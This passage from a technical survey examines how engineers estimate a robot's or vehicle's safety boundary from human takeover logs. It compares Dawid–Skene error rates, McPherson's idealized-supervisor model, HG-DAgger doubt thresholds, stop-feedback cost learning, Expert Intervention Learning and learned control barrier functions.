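In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) treated a similar problem in medicine, where doctors record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the right one. Applied to takeovers, their model assumes that each state is truly safe or unsafe and that each operator has two error rates: how often they take over in safe states and how often they sit still in unsafe ones. The program starts from a majority vote, estimates each operator's error rates against it, uses those rates to recompute the probability that each state is unsafe, and repeats until the numbers settle. The update for one state is

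odds of unsafe = prior odds × product over operators of P(response | unsafe)/P(response | safe)

A steady operator might take over in 95% of unsafe states and 5% of safe ones, and a nervous operator in 95% of unsafe states and 60% of safe ones. A takeover by the steady operator multiplies the odds that the state is unsafe by 19, while one by the nervous operator multiplies them by only 1.6. But when the nervous operator does not take over, the odds that the state is safe rise eightfold. If the nervous operator takes over and the steady one does not, a state that began at even odds has an 8% chance of being unsafe. Giving each person a single reliability weight would ignore the fact that a nervous operator's decision not to take over is much stronger evidence than their takeovers.

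The method requires several people's responses to the same states. Ordinary takeover logs rarely contain these, because a takeover changes the rest of the run, but they can be collected by showing recorded runs to many people, as in the tunnel study. The model also assumes that operators' errors are independent given a state's true class, which is doubtful near the boundary, where everyone finds the judgement hard.

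The learning method of Zhang and colleagues penalises the robot for the step before each takeover and rewards it for finishing the task, without rating the operators. It estimates the whole range of rewards that may follow an action and prefers actions whose less favourable outcomes are still good. On a simulated box-arranging task, removing this preference lowered the success rate by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. The method is useful for training a robot when operators are inconsistent, but it does not estimate where any of them would draw a boundary, because the range of rewards mixes their inconsistency with ordinary success and failure.

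### Agreement without accuracy

Adding operators reduces the error from individual offsets but does not change μ, the bias they share. With a thousand drivers in the example, the standard error would be about 0.25 m, but the estimate would still be about 35 m, which is 10 m from the true edge. People can share a bias because they had the same training, watch through the same camera, or judge danger by the same visual cue, looming.

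Reliability weighting can make this worse. With the obstacle 27 m ahead, four of the five drivers would already have taken over, although the car can still stop. The majority label is therefore "unsafe", so the algorithm counts the driver who waits until 22 m as having missed a danger and gives that driver less weight. The "true" class it estimates is a weighted consensus of the drivers' judgments.

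In the study by Jiang and colleagues, novices timed their interventions most consistently. They were also confident, rating their interventions 7.0 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediate one. Yet the robot did not cover significantly more area after a novice's intervention than it did alone. An engineer who weighted people by consistency or confidence would have favoured the group whose help was least useful. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave confidence ratings, and area covered measures usefulness, not safety, but consistency is still a poor substitute for accuracy.

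### Trust, fatigue and learning

So far each operator's offset has been constant. Over weeks of supervision it may drift, which adds a term to the model:

margin = μ + bᵢ + gᵢ(t) + e

Growing trust, for example, can move the cautious driver's takeover point from 36.6 m to the true edge at 25 m. If this happens during a project, the driver labels a state at 33 m unsafe in the first month and safe in the last, even though the true edge has not moved. Feng points out that software updates can change a vehicle's competence and leave a stored profile of its driver out of date. If an update made the controller worse, this driver might keep taking over at 25 m until something went wrong.

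Trust does not always have this effect. In the shape-sorting study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, people made more unnecessary corrections to the better robot, so an engineer should measure the drift rather than assume its direction.

Fatigue probably lengthens latency. At 20 m/s, an extra 0.3 s moves a takeover 6 m closer to the obstacle. Growing trust can also move takeovers closer, so the two can look alike in a log. Comparing the end of one shift with the start of the next helps to tell them apart, because a night's sleep should undo fatigue but not trust. They also call for different remedies. As Feng notes, a person can be willing to leave the driving to the car and also unable to resume control.

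Operators can also learn to intervene sooner with experience. One novice in the tunnel study said after one mission that they could have acted sooner on a stationary robot, and after another reported stepping in as soon as the difficulty persisted. But the test drivers in the California reports reacted more slowly as their mileage grew.

A falling takeover rate does not show which of these changes has occurred, because the controller usually improves at the same time. One remedy is to show each operator the same few recorded runs every week and ask when they would take over. The controller's behaviour in those runs is fixed, so any shift in the answers comes from the operator.

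### What an uninterrupted state means

Drift changes the meaning of silence as much as the timing of takeovers. Suppose that 2% of states are dangerous and that an attentive operator takes over in 95% of those and in 5% of the others. An operator who is looking elsewhere never takes over. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an uninterrupted state was dangerous after all:

| Share of time spent watching | Dangerous states among the uninterrupted ones |
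|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

An operator who divides attention equally between two robots leaves ten times as many dangerous states labeled "safe" as one who watches a single robot. When an operator watches each robot only a quarter of the time, the engineer learns hardly more from the absence of a takeover than from having no supervisor. Recording where operators look would let the engineer discard the periods when a robot was unwatched, but a person can look at the road without understanding what is happening there.

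Supervisors may also stay silent because they have seen the problem and are waiting to see if the robot recovers. In the tunnel study, an intermediate participant reported giving a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 s because it sometimes freed itself. An experienced participant thought afterwards that, with more patience, they might not have needed to step in at all. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) finds that decisions to intervene depend on the robot's preceding path as well as its current state. The better supervisors know the robot, the more often they may stay silent in states they already consider a failure in progress, and a fitted boundary may then count those states as safe. This error is probably smaller with a fast car, where waiting is riskier than it is with a robot stuck in a tunnel.

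### Written takeover protocols

Studies differ in how much they tell supervisors about when to act. *MILE* showed its participants three runs of the robot so that they knew its abilities, and gave no instructions on how often to intervene. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every minor mistake made training less efficient, so they wrote a standard operating procedure for takeovers and kept the same operator for all methods on a given task.

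A detailed example comes from robotic assembly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, trained a simulated robot arm to fit window panels into wall openings with 2 mm of clearance on each side. The operator was to take over on visible cues:

- loss of visible clearance, or uneven contact that suggested wedging
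- stalled insertion, repeated attempts to reinsert the panel, or prolonged contact without progress
- an unstable suction grip

Mild inefficiency was not a reason to take over. The operator judged the cues from the same camera images and robot readings that the learning program received. This helps with labelling because it avoids takeovers prompted by something missing from the recorded state.

The robot trained with takeovers seated all 100 test panels when the panels started in a prepared rack, while a version trained without takeovers seated 87. When the robot first had to pick the panels up from the ground, the scores were 100 and 76. In the rack experiment, the share of time under human control fell from about 25% to nearly zero within half an hour. This fall alone could not show whether the robot had improved or the operator had come to trust it more, but separate tests without takeovers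 showed at least 95% success by then, so growing trust was not the only cause.

The protocol is less useful for locating the boundary of the safe set, because one person provided all the demonstrations and takeovers. Jin and colleagues chose this for consistency. The 12 minutes of human control in the rack experiment amount to some 7,200 recorded steps, but they all come from that one operator, so nobody can separate the operator's offset from the population mean. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure variation between operators. They also report only one training session per method, because fatigue and drifting responses would make repeated sessions hard to compare. Part of the difference between methods may therefore come from the operator's state during each session.

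The written cues also introduce bias, because several describe a lack of progress and so mix delay with danger. The protocol also allowed "coverage" takeovers, in which the operator stepped in under mild, low-risk conditions to show the robot how to recover. These are useful for training, but unless the log records their purpose, they put unsafe labels on states that were chosen because they were safe. Even the safety takeovers were meant to prevent jams that the robot was unlikely to resolve before the episode ended, and episodes lasted at most 60 s. A longer time limit would have moved the boundary these takeovers marked.

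A protocol replaces personal habits with a common rule. Suppose a company trains its drivers to take over at a time to collision of 3 s, and this cuts τ from 8 m to 3 m. Ten takeovers from each of ten drivers now give a standard error of 1 m instead of 2.6 m. But at 20 m/s the drivers still act 35 m before the true edge, so a boundary fitted to their takeovers reflects the company's instruction rather than the true edge. A protocol also changes what can be inferred when operators don't intervene. Under a rule against correcting small mistakes, an operator may dislike a state but leave it alone because of the rule.

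## Estimating the boundary that the supervisor has in mind

Takeovers that follow a habit or an instruction still carry information about the person who made them. McPherson and colleagues built their method on this, estimating each supervisor's perceived safe set rather than the true one, so that robots could stay inside it and stop alarming that person needlessly. Their derivation also shows which parts of a boundary can be determined from takeover states.

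### The noisy idealized supervisor

Cognitive scientists have modelled people who watch moving objects as running a rough mental simulation of what will happen next. McPherson and colleagues assume that a supervisor does the same with a robot. The robot moves according to its true dynamics f, but the supervisor predicts its motion with a mental model f_S, which may be wrong. A value function V_S follows from f_S just as V follows from f. The perceived safe set is then

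Ω_S = {x : V_S(x) ≥ μ}

where μ is this supervisor's margin, measured on the scale of the value function. In the running example, a driver who believes that the brakes manage only 6 m/s² has

V_S(d, v) = d − v²/12

With a margin of 5 m, this driver takes over at 20 m/s when 38.3 m remain, 13.3 m before the true edge. The mistaken belief about the brakes accounts for 8.3 m of that, and the margin accounts for the other 5 m.

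Since nobody takes over at exactly the same value of V_S every time, the model adds noise. The supervisor takes over when V_S falls to μ + w, where w is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The Boltzmann distribution, a more common model of imperfect choice, gives higher-value options higher probability. As Scobee (2020) points out in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that would make takeovers most probable in the states of highest value, as far from the obstacle as possible.

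McPherson and colleagues attribute the noise to observation errors and varying reaction times. A normal distribution fits reaction times poorly because they have a long tail of slow responses. The model also has no separate term for the average delay, so the delay lowers μ.

A subtler problem is that the model draws new noise at every safety judgement, while the estimation below treats each takeover as a single draw. Suppose that a driver at 20 m/s judges ten times a second, with μ = 10 m, σ = 5 m and independent noise each time. The first "unsafe" judgement triggers the takeover, even if it is an error, and no later judgement can offset it. The average takeover therefore happens at a value of about 12 m instead of 10 m.

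### Fitting the supervisor's value function

Let a log contain p takeover states, and let V_j be the value that some candidate value function gives to the j-th of them. If these values come from a normal distribution, the logarithm of their likelihood is

ln L = −(p/2) ln(2πσ²) − Σ (V_j − μ)²/(2σ²)

Setting the derivatives with respect to μ and σ² to zero gives the most likely parameters:

μ̂ = (1/p) Σ V_j and σ̂² = (1/p) Σ (V_j − μ̂)²

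These are simply the mean and variance of the values at the takeover states. To compare candidates, one puts the estimates back into the likelihood, which leaves

ln L* = −(p/2) (ln(2πσ̂²) + 1)

The number of takeovers is the same for every candidate, so the method selects the one with the smallest σ̂. This is the imaginary robot for which the takeovers happened at the most similar levels of danger.

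For the driver who believes in 6 m/s² and keeps 5 m in hand, noise-free takeovers come at 13.3 m, 38.3 m and 80 m for speeds of 10, 20 and 30 m/s. Three candidates give these states the following values, in metres:

| Candidate braking power | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s | Mean (μ̂) | Spread (σ̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 3.3 | −1.7 | −10.0 | −2.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 m/s² | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
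| 8 m/s² (true) | 7.1 | 13.3 | 23.8 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

The true braking power fits worst, because the driver did not use it.

Most systems have no formula for how V changes with the assumed dynamics, since each value function requires solving a separate control problem. McPherson and colleagues therefore computed a library of value functions in advance, one for each of a range of assumed dynamics, and picked the best.

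Choosing by the smallest spread has the weakness of favouring value functions that are flat where the takeovers happened. For example, a supervisor might imagine that a vehicle that cannot brake also cannot turn. If the vehicle heads for the middle of an obstacle, its worst future moment is the same from every distance, so every takeover gets the same value and the spread is zero. The braking car does not have this problem, because its value changes by one metre for each metre of gap, whatever the assumed braking power.

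### Keeping the estimate inside the true safe set

The estimated set could still extend past the true edge. To prevent this, McPherson and colleagues add a prior, which weights the candidates before any data come in. It gives equal weight to candidates whose unsafe region contains the entire true unsafe region, and zero to all others. This amounts to assuming that supervisors never overestimate how agile the robot is. They also replace μ̂ with zero whenever it is negative, since nobody intends to act after the point of no return. This replacement also penalises the vehicle that cannot turn, whose takeovers all have the same negative value.

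The restriction also ensures that a real robot can always stay inside the set that the method learns, because it can perform any manoeuvre that a less agile imaginary one can. The fast car could not always stay inside the set of states with a time to collision above 3 s.

But the prior can also replace the data. Suppose a driver believes in brakes of 10 m/s² and keeps a 5 m margin. The takeovers come at 10 m, 25 m and 50 m for the same three speeds, and the last ends in a crash because the true edge at 30 m/s is at 56.3 m. The prior limits the engineer to braking powers of 8 m/s² or less. The best of these is 8 m/s², where the mean value is −0.8 m and therefore becomes zero. The learned boundary is exactly the true edge, but the engineer supplied it through the prior and could have computed it without any takeover data.

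### Supervising teams of simulated robots

McPherson and colleagues tested the model with simulated vehicles that moved at a constant speed and could only steer, a standard model known as the Dubins car. With position (x, y) and heading θ, it reads

x′ = 3 cos θ, y′ = 3 sin θ, θ′ = u, with |u| ≤ 1

The tightest turn has a radius of 3 units. If an obstacle of radius 1 lies straight ahead, the last chance to turn away comes 1.65 units from its surface. A turning limit of 0.75, instead of 1, best fit one participant's takeovers. With that limit, the tightest turn has a radius of 4 units and the last chance comes 2 units from the surface, before any margin is added.

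The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants steered a robot with the keyboard for one minute to learn how it moved.
2. They watched robots drive towards an obstacle and decided when to intervene. The 440 takeover points reported from this phase were the data for the fit, with candidate turning limits from 0 to 3.
3. They supervised teams of robots that crossed a screen with ten obstacles. In 80% of encounters, a robot detected the obstacle and avoided it. In the rest it drove on blindly, and the participant could remove the obstacle before the crash.

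In the third phase, participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash. By the cost-ratio rule, removing an obstacle was worthwhile only when a crash was more likely than not. The chance that a robot had missed an obstacle began at 20%, so a participant needed evidence that raised those odds at least fourfold, and the only evidence was how the robot moved.

If robots use the learned set to turn away from every detected obstacle before they leave the supervisor's perceived safe set, a robot seen outside that set must have missed the obstacle. An ideal supervisor who acts only then makes no unneeded takeovers. A noisy supervisor still makes some, but robots that turn at μ + 2σ would avoid over 97% of the states in which that supervisor takes over. The experiment used the less cautious level μ.

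Each participant worked with teams that turned at the edge of one of three sets: the true safe set (standard), the participant's own fitted set (learned), or a set computed from the true dynamics with the obstacle doubled in size (conservative).

| Set | Phase 2 takeovers inside it | Predicted unneeded takeovers | Average observed per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
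| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 (expected) | 55.4% | 7.31 | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37.3% |

The predictions assume that a phase 2 takeover inside a set would have been unneeded if the robot had been about to turn at that set's edge. They come close to the observed rates, but this agreement tests less of the model than it seems to. The figure of 220 comes from placing the edge at the mean of a symmetric distribution, not from a count, and any boundary that split the takeovers in half would have given the same 55.4%. The result therefore supports the idea that takeovers scatter around some personal boundary, but does not show that the fitted dynamics give that boundary the right shape.

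The fall from 12.54 to 7.31 was statistically significant (p = 0.033), as was the larger fall with the conservative set (p < 0.01). The difference between the learned and conservative sets was not significant, so fitting a set to each person did not prove better at preventing unneeded takeovers than doubling the obstacle. The learned set did allow shorter detours than the conservative set for 9 of the 11 participants analysed. Participants seem not to have cared, since their stated preferences between the two did not differ significantly from neutral (p = 0.8). They also did not trust the learned team significantly more than the standard one (p = 0.21). McPherson and colleagues suspect that people valued being able to tell whether a robot had seen the obstacle more than short paths.

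Three people's fitted sets resembled the standard set, three resembled the conservative one, and the other five had a different shape, with gentle turns that began early. Eleven people are too few to establish types of supervisor, but the last group suggests that some people object to sharp manoeuvres as well as to late ones.

For a safety boundary, it matters more that McPherson and colleagues excluded participants whose fitted sets were not conservative, instead of applying the prior. They describe 12 participants and analyse 11, without stating how many they excluded for this reason. The rule removes people who habitually act too late, whose takeovers would pull a fitted boundary past the true edge. The finding that 90% of takeover points lay inside the true safe set therefore isn't evidence that supervisors in general are cautious. Even with this selection, the other 43 points lay outside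 the set, so people who are safe on average evidently still take over too late occasionally.

The exclusion also makes the benefit look more general than it is. A supervisor who tolerates robots beyond the true edge of the safe set would rarely be alarmed by a robot that turns at that edge, so there would be few unneeded takeovers to prevent.

### What takeover states can identify

The mean μ̂ and the chosen dynamics together describe where the supervisor acts. To see what else the data could reveal, let the driver in the running example keep a fixed margin m in metres plus a headway, which is a margin in seconds. With a_S for the braking power that the driver believes in, the logged distance becomes

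D = m + (headway − latency) × v + v²/(2a_S) + noise

An ordinary regression of D on v and v² recovers the three coefficients if the log contains takeovers at three or more speeds. The constant is the fixed margin, and the quadratic coefficient gives the braking power the driver believes is available. The linear coefficient gives only headway minus latency, however many takeovers the log contains. A driver with a headway of 1.5 s and a latency of 1 s produces the same log as one with 2.5 s and 2 s, although the second driver, who reacts a second later, would be in far more danger if something ran into the road.

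The true braking power a does not appear in the equation. If a driver believes the car can brake at 6 m/s², the takeovers look the same whether it can actually brake at 8 m/s², 6 m/s² or, on a wet road that the driver has misjudged, 4 m/s². With m = 5 m and a linear coefficient of 0.5 s, this driver takes over at 95 m when travelling at 30 m/s. The true edge at that speed is at 56.3 m if the car can brake at 8 m/s², 75 m at 6 m/s² and 112.5 m at 4 m/s², so the car crashes in the last case.

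The car's motion after a takeover does depend on its real brakes. If a driver travelling at 30 m/s stops within 95 m, the car can brake at 4.7 m/s² or more. In *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, McPherson (2022) explains that the method deliberately uses only the starting state of each takeover, not how the human then drives to safety. This keeps the data small and isolates the supervisor's judgement, but it discards the part of the log that bears on the true boundary of the safe set.

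A cautious driver can behave like one who believes the brakes are weaker, so a_S is the braking power the driver acts on, which may be lower than the value they would give if asked. A latency that follows the looming model is also absorbed into the constant.

The original model has no headway term, which distorts its estimates of the other parameters. For the braking car, picking the candidate with the smallest spread is the same as regressing D on v² alone, with μ as the constant term. For the driver above, who takes over at 18.3 m, 48.3 m and 95 m, this gives a braking power of 5.2 m/s² instead of 6 and a margin of 9.3 m instead of 5. The fitted distances are off by less than a metre at all three speeds, so a scatter of a few metres in the takeover distances would hide the mistake. The fitted boundary describes well where this driver acts between 10 and 30 m/s, but it is the wrong explanation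 of why they act there, and its predictions would become less accurate at higher speeds.

The Dubins experiment could not have separated these terms in any case, because every robot moved at the same speed.

### A threshold on the policy's doubt

Some engineers avoid modelling the supervisor's beliefs and look instead at the state of the learning program when the person steps in. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) did this in *HG-DAgger*, which introduced the method of that name. The program trains several neural networks on the same driving data and averages their outputs. Where the networks disagree, the program has probably seen too little data. Kelly and colleagues measure this "doubt" from the variances of the outputs, such as steering angle and speed:

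doubt = √(variance₁² + variance₂² + …)

Whenever the human takes over, the program logs the policy's doubt. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of these entries (the final ten if there are 40 takeovers), and the estimated safe region contains all states with a doubt of τ or less. Kelly and colleagues discard the earlier entries because they come from half-trained policies, whose doubt is a poor guide to that of the finished one. They chose a quarter as a compromise between relevance and quantity, since the most relevant takeovers come from the final training round, when the improved policy needed less human input.

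In simulation, the policy had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues started it from states near the obstacles, some below the threshold and some above. It collided about once every 1,650 m after starting below the threshold and once every 133 m after starting above. It also left the road 20 times as often after starting above. The threshold therefore separates states that look alike but differ greatly in risk.

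That risk is specific to one policy, so the method estimates something like the policy's safe set. Doubt measures even that only indirectly, because it depends on how familiar a state is. Kelly and colleagues argue that human drivers avoid dangerous regions, so data are scarce there and doubt is high. But HG-DAgger collects its new data while the human is recovering from dangerous situations, which makes dangerous states more familiar. If the training data contained many late rescue attempts from 15 m at 20 m/s, the networks might output nearly the same action there, even though the car cannot stop. An empty road of an unfamiliar width could produce more doubt.

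Another test compared the estimated region with free space on the road in 40 random arrangements of obstacles. The learned threshold was close to the best possible one on every measure, and raising it by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe. As Kelly and colleagues note, however, free space is everything outside the keep-out set, including points from which a collision is already inevitable. A perfect score would therefore still not place the boundary at the true edge of the safe set.

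Distortions in the takeover signal affect this threshold as they affect μ̂. A slow supervisor lets the policy go further into unfamiliar states, which raises the logged doubt and enlarges the estimated region. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where the human cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. Because τ is a mean, roughly half of the takeovers used to compute it lie in the region the method classifies as safe.

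### Stop signals as evidence of hidden costs

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) reason backwards from a stop to the danger that may have prompted it. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, a supervisor can halt a learning agent, which then starts again from the beginning. Each action a in state s has an unknown cost c(s, a) that is high in dangerous places. When the agent follows policy π, the probability of a stop is

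P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α × E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)])

The sum runs over all future steps t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to distant ones. The poster for the same work, Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023), describes α as the supervisor's "worriedness" and γ as how far ahead they look. Raising α or γ makes stops come earlier.

Suppose that the car approaches the obstacle with a controller that won't brake, that time runs in steps of 0.1 s, and that a collision costs C. With n steps to go, the expected sum is γⁿC. If γ = 0.9 and αC = 10, the chance of a stop in any single step is 5% when 5 s remain and 35% when 3 s remain. These chances accumulate as the car approaches, and the probability that the supervisor has not yet stopped it is

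exp(−αC γⁿ/(1 − γ))

This falls to one half 4.7 s before the collision, or 94 m away at 20 m/s. A supervisor with twice the worry α typically stops the car 13 m earlier. Doubling the collision penalty C has the same effect, because only the product αC enters the formula. The engineer therefore can't tell from stop signals whether the place is dangerous or the supervisor is nervous without assuming a value for α or C. Poletti and colleagues set α to 1.

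To estimate the costs, they describe each state and action by a list of features and give each feature an unknown weight. They start with a prior that favours small weights, then use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to draw many sets of weights, each in proportion to how well it agrees with the prior and the recorded signals. The engineer gets a range of plausible costs and can see where the data leave the costs uncertain.

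McPherson and colleagues assume the obstacles' locations are known and estimate how the supervisor thinks the robot moves. Poletti and colleagues instead start from the agent's policy, or the supervisor's idea of it, and estimate which states are hazardous. This is closer to finding the keep-out set than the safe set, which helps when the dynamics are known, because the true edge of the safe set can then be calculated. But γ alone has to account for how early the supervisor intervenes. If the assumed horizon is too short, the program will account for early stops by placing hazards where there are none.

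The poster's algorithm counts every step without a stop as evidence of low cost, including the steps shortly before a stop. It draws a weaker conclusion from these steps than the usual labelling does, since a supervisor may well let a moderately dangerous state pass. The formula has no term for latency, so the steps taken while a slow supervisor reacts still lower the estimated costs.

Poletti and colleagues tested the method in a simulated arena with one goal and five hazards. After 100 rounds of ten feedback signals each, the agent collected about five times the reward of the best agent trained without feedback. But the signals came from a program following the same formula as the method, so the result shows that the estimation works when the model is right.

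They also asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent and say whether and when they would stop it. The published comparison covers four of the videos. In three of the four, at least one of several values of γ, from 0.7 to 0.98, gave a time close to the human median. This test is lenient because a match with any of the values counts, and it does not show that one γ would suit the same person in every situation.

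### Later work

Takeovers reveal something about a perceived boundary only when the supervisor thinks the robot is already doing badly. Scobee gives this as a reason for using demonstrations, in which people perform the task themselves. If a demonstrator avoids a shortcut, the program estimates how likely that would be without any prohibition, and infers a constraint if it would be unlikely. McPherson extended this approach to systems with random disturbances. In one example, an unconstrained agent would have avoided a square on the direct route only 29% of the time, so the program marked it as forbidden. Demonstrations are also limited, because nobody can tell from them whether a person avoids a place that was never on the way.

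Other papers refine the feedback that the human provides. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked, so the method can treat some violations as worse than others. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) reduces the human's workload by asking for a judgement only when the agent produces an unfamiliar trajectory. *Online Learning of Human Constraints from Feedback in Shared Autonomy* (Zhu, Le and colleagues, 2024) accounts for differences between people by learning a model of the constraints of the person the program is working with.

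*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that limits the error rate on new examples based on past examples of the same kind. When the examples come from human feedback, an error means a disagreement with the human, so the limit would hold equally well for a supervisor who always acts 10 m too late.

The idealized supervisor can be used only when the system is simple enough for reachability calculations, but progress on value functions could widen its use. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) does these calculations in a latent space, a compressed description of the situation that a neural network learns. In principle, an engineer could build the library of candidates in that space and fit them to takeovers in tasks such as handling fragile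 objects, where nobody can write down the dynamics by hand. Checking that the fitted set is conservative would still require a trustworthy value function for the real system.

Much recent work on robot learning uses takeovers without estimating a boundary from them. In the window-panel experiments of Jin and colleagues, the operator keeps the robot within a "safety–recoverability envelope", and the learning program treats the human's actions as ordinary steps of experience. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning program chooses when to intervene, what corrective action to take, and when to return control, while the human remains as a safety backstop. Most logged interventions in such a system would reflect the second program's rule. The few human takeovers would come from situations where that program had failed to act, so a boundary fitted to them would describe only those situations.

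## Fitting a boundary function to takeover labels

An engineer can treat takeovers as labels without a theory of what supervisors believe. The program then needs only a list of good and bad examples and a function flexible enough to separate them. The laws of motion can supply some of the information the labels lack, because a set is not safe if no control can keep the car inside it, even if the set fits the labels.

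### Expert Intervention Learning

The scheme of Spencer and colleagues learns a score Q(s, a), where a higher value means a worse action a in state s. The robot always picks the action with the lowest score. Three inequalities shape the score:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions well before a takeover, which count as good enough
- Q(s, a) > B for its actions in the run-up, which count as bad
- Q(s, a_human) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′, in each state where the human had control

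The threshold B is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to zero. To make the problem easier to solve, they replace each inequality with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation:

good: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)

bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a))

human control: Σ max(0, Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a′))

The program minimises the sum of the first two penalties plus λ times the third, over all the data collected so far. In the experiments λ was 1.

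Unlike action values in reinforcement learning, this score doesn't have to be consistent from one step to the next. That makes it easy to fit, but it is a serious gap for a safety boundary, because the program may classify a state as good when every state that can follow it is bad. The penalties also don't require a clear separation between good and bad states. A score equal to B everywhere incurs no penalty, even though it can't tell any states apart. Training that started from a very bad policy evidently did not end with such a score.

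The main test used a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose 15 because the car's planner looked that many steps (about 3 m) ahead, and the car had usually been planning to enter a bad state for that long before it got there. Human reaction times were shorter, so the choice of 15 steps reflects the planner more than the supervisor.

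Over 24 rounds of 70 steps each, one person taught the car to take a sharp right turn. The table gives the number of steps each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions, how abruptly the trained car steered, and how far it stayed from obstacles on average.

| Method | Steps under human control | All steps | Jerkiness | Distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full demonstrations | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
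| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

On the real car, learning from the timing of takeovers needed more data than HG-DAgger, which learns only from the recoveries, but it gave a smoother ride because recoveries tend to be abrupt. In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning needed the least data of all the methods. The test used only one supervisor and one corner, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The last column shows a larger gap, with the human keeping about 0.7 m from obstacles and the trained car about 0.4 m. Once the human no longer takes over, the score does not reward the car for keeping the distance a person would.

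In tests with a simulated supervisor whose threshold could be adjusted, the car learned best when the threshold was moderate. A supervisor who stepped in too readily kept the car out of states it could have learned from, and one who stepped in too rarely gave it too little feedback. An engineer who wants a boundary has a different problem, because the supervisor's threshold determines the size of the good region, whatever its effect on learning. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the work, describes a human supervisor who had practised stepping in at about the same estimated badness each time, judged for example by time to collision. A score trained on such takeovers would reproduce that threshold as a boundary like d = 3v.

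The journal version also tested an inconsistent supervisor, a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar images from a racing game. The learner improved quickly and then stalled, and the result depended heavily on its starting parameters. Some policy found during training provably comes close to the lowest achievable loss, even if the supervisor only presses an emergency stop. But the loss measures disagreement with the labels, so when the labels contradict each other, even the lowest achievable loss is high.

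### Classifying blocked actions

*Trial without Error* (2017) appeared three years before the paper by Spencer and colleagues. In it, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate a human's decisions to block an action. Two of the researchers supervised programs playing slowed-down Atari games for 4.5 hours and replaced any action that would have led to a catastrophe. The classifier then blocked actions with the games running at full speed. The researchers set its alarm threshold low, accepting false alarms so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible.

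The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the playing program found situations that it misclassified. These catastrophes were all "locally avoidable", meaning that a last-moment change of course could avert them. In Pong, for example, the paddle had to stay out of a zone at the bottom of the screen, and it could turn back right at the edge. Almost every state outside such a keep-out set is safe, so a person who blocks at the last moment marks the true edge quite accurately. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The same is true of the braking car's crash, which becomes unavoidable well before contact.

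### Three conditions for a learned barrier

A control barrier function has to do more than separate labels. Robey and colleagues turn its definition into three conditions on sampled states, each with a small positive slack γ:

1. h(x) ≥ γ_s at safe points.
2. h(x) ≤ −γ_u at unsafe points.
3. dh/dt + α(h(x)) ≥ γ_d at recorded pairs of state x and control u, where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that control.

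The third condition links each state to what follows it, which the score of Spencer and colleagues does not do. It requires the dynamics f(x, u), since these determine dh/dt. For neural networks, Robey and colleagues replace the strict conditions with penalties and minimise

‖θ‖² + λ_s Σ max(0, γ_s − h) + λ_u Σ max(0, h + γ_u) + λ_d Σ max(0, γ_d − dh/dt − α(h))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the λs weight the conditions against each other.

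If a safe point lies very close to an unsafe one, h has to change steeply between them. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the first condition for safe points closer than (γ_s + γ_u)/L to any unsafe point, where L is the steepest slope they allow. With slacks of 3 m and 0.5 m and a maximum slope of 1 m per metre of gap, the car's program would drop that condition for safe points within 3.5 m of an unsafe one.

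The method was tested on two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. In one version, people supplied the demonstrations by flying both aircraft through a web page. From every starting position tried, the function trained on these flights kept the aircraft apart. The unsafe points came from a computer that sampled states with the aircraft too close together, so no person marked any state unsafe.

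An engineer could use a takeover log by putting takeover states and the states leading up to them in the unsafe list, and uninterrupted states in the safe list. No barrier function trained this way on real supervisors' takeovers seems to have appeared by October 2026, so its behaviour must be inferred from the conditions. The closest studies each lack part of this approach. The aircraft study used human demonstrations instead of takeovers, and Spencer and colleagues used real takeovers without the third condition. Robey and colleagues also describe an earlier method that separated safe from unsafe states with a standard classifier, and object that its training did not ensure that any control could keep the system inside the learned region.

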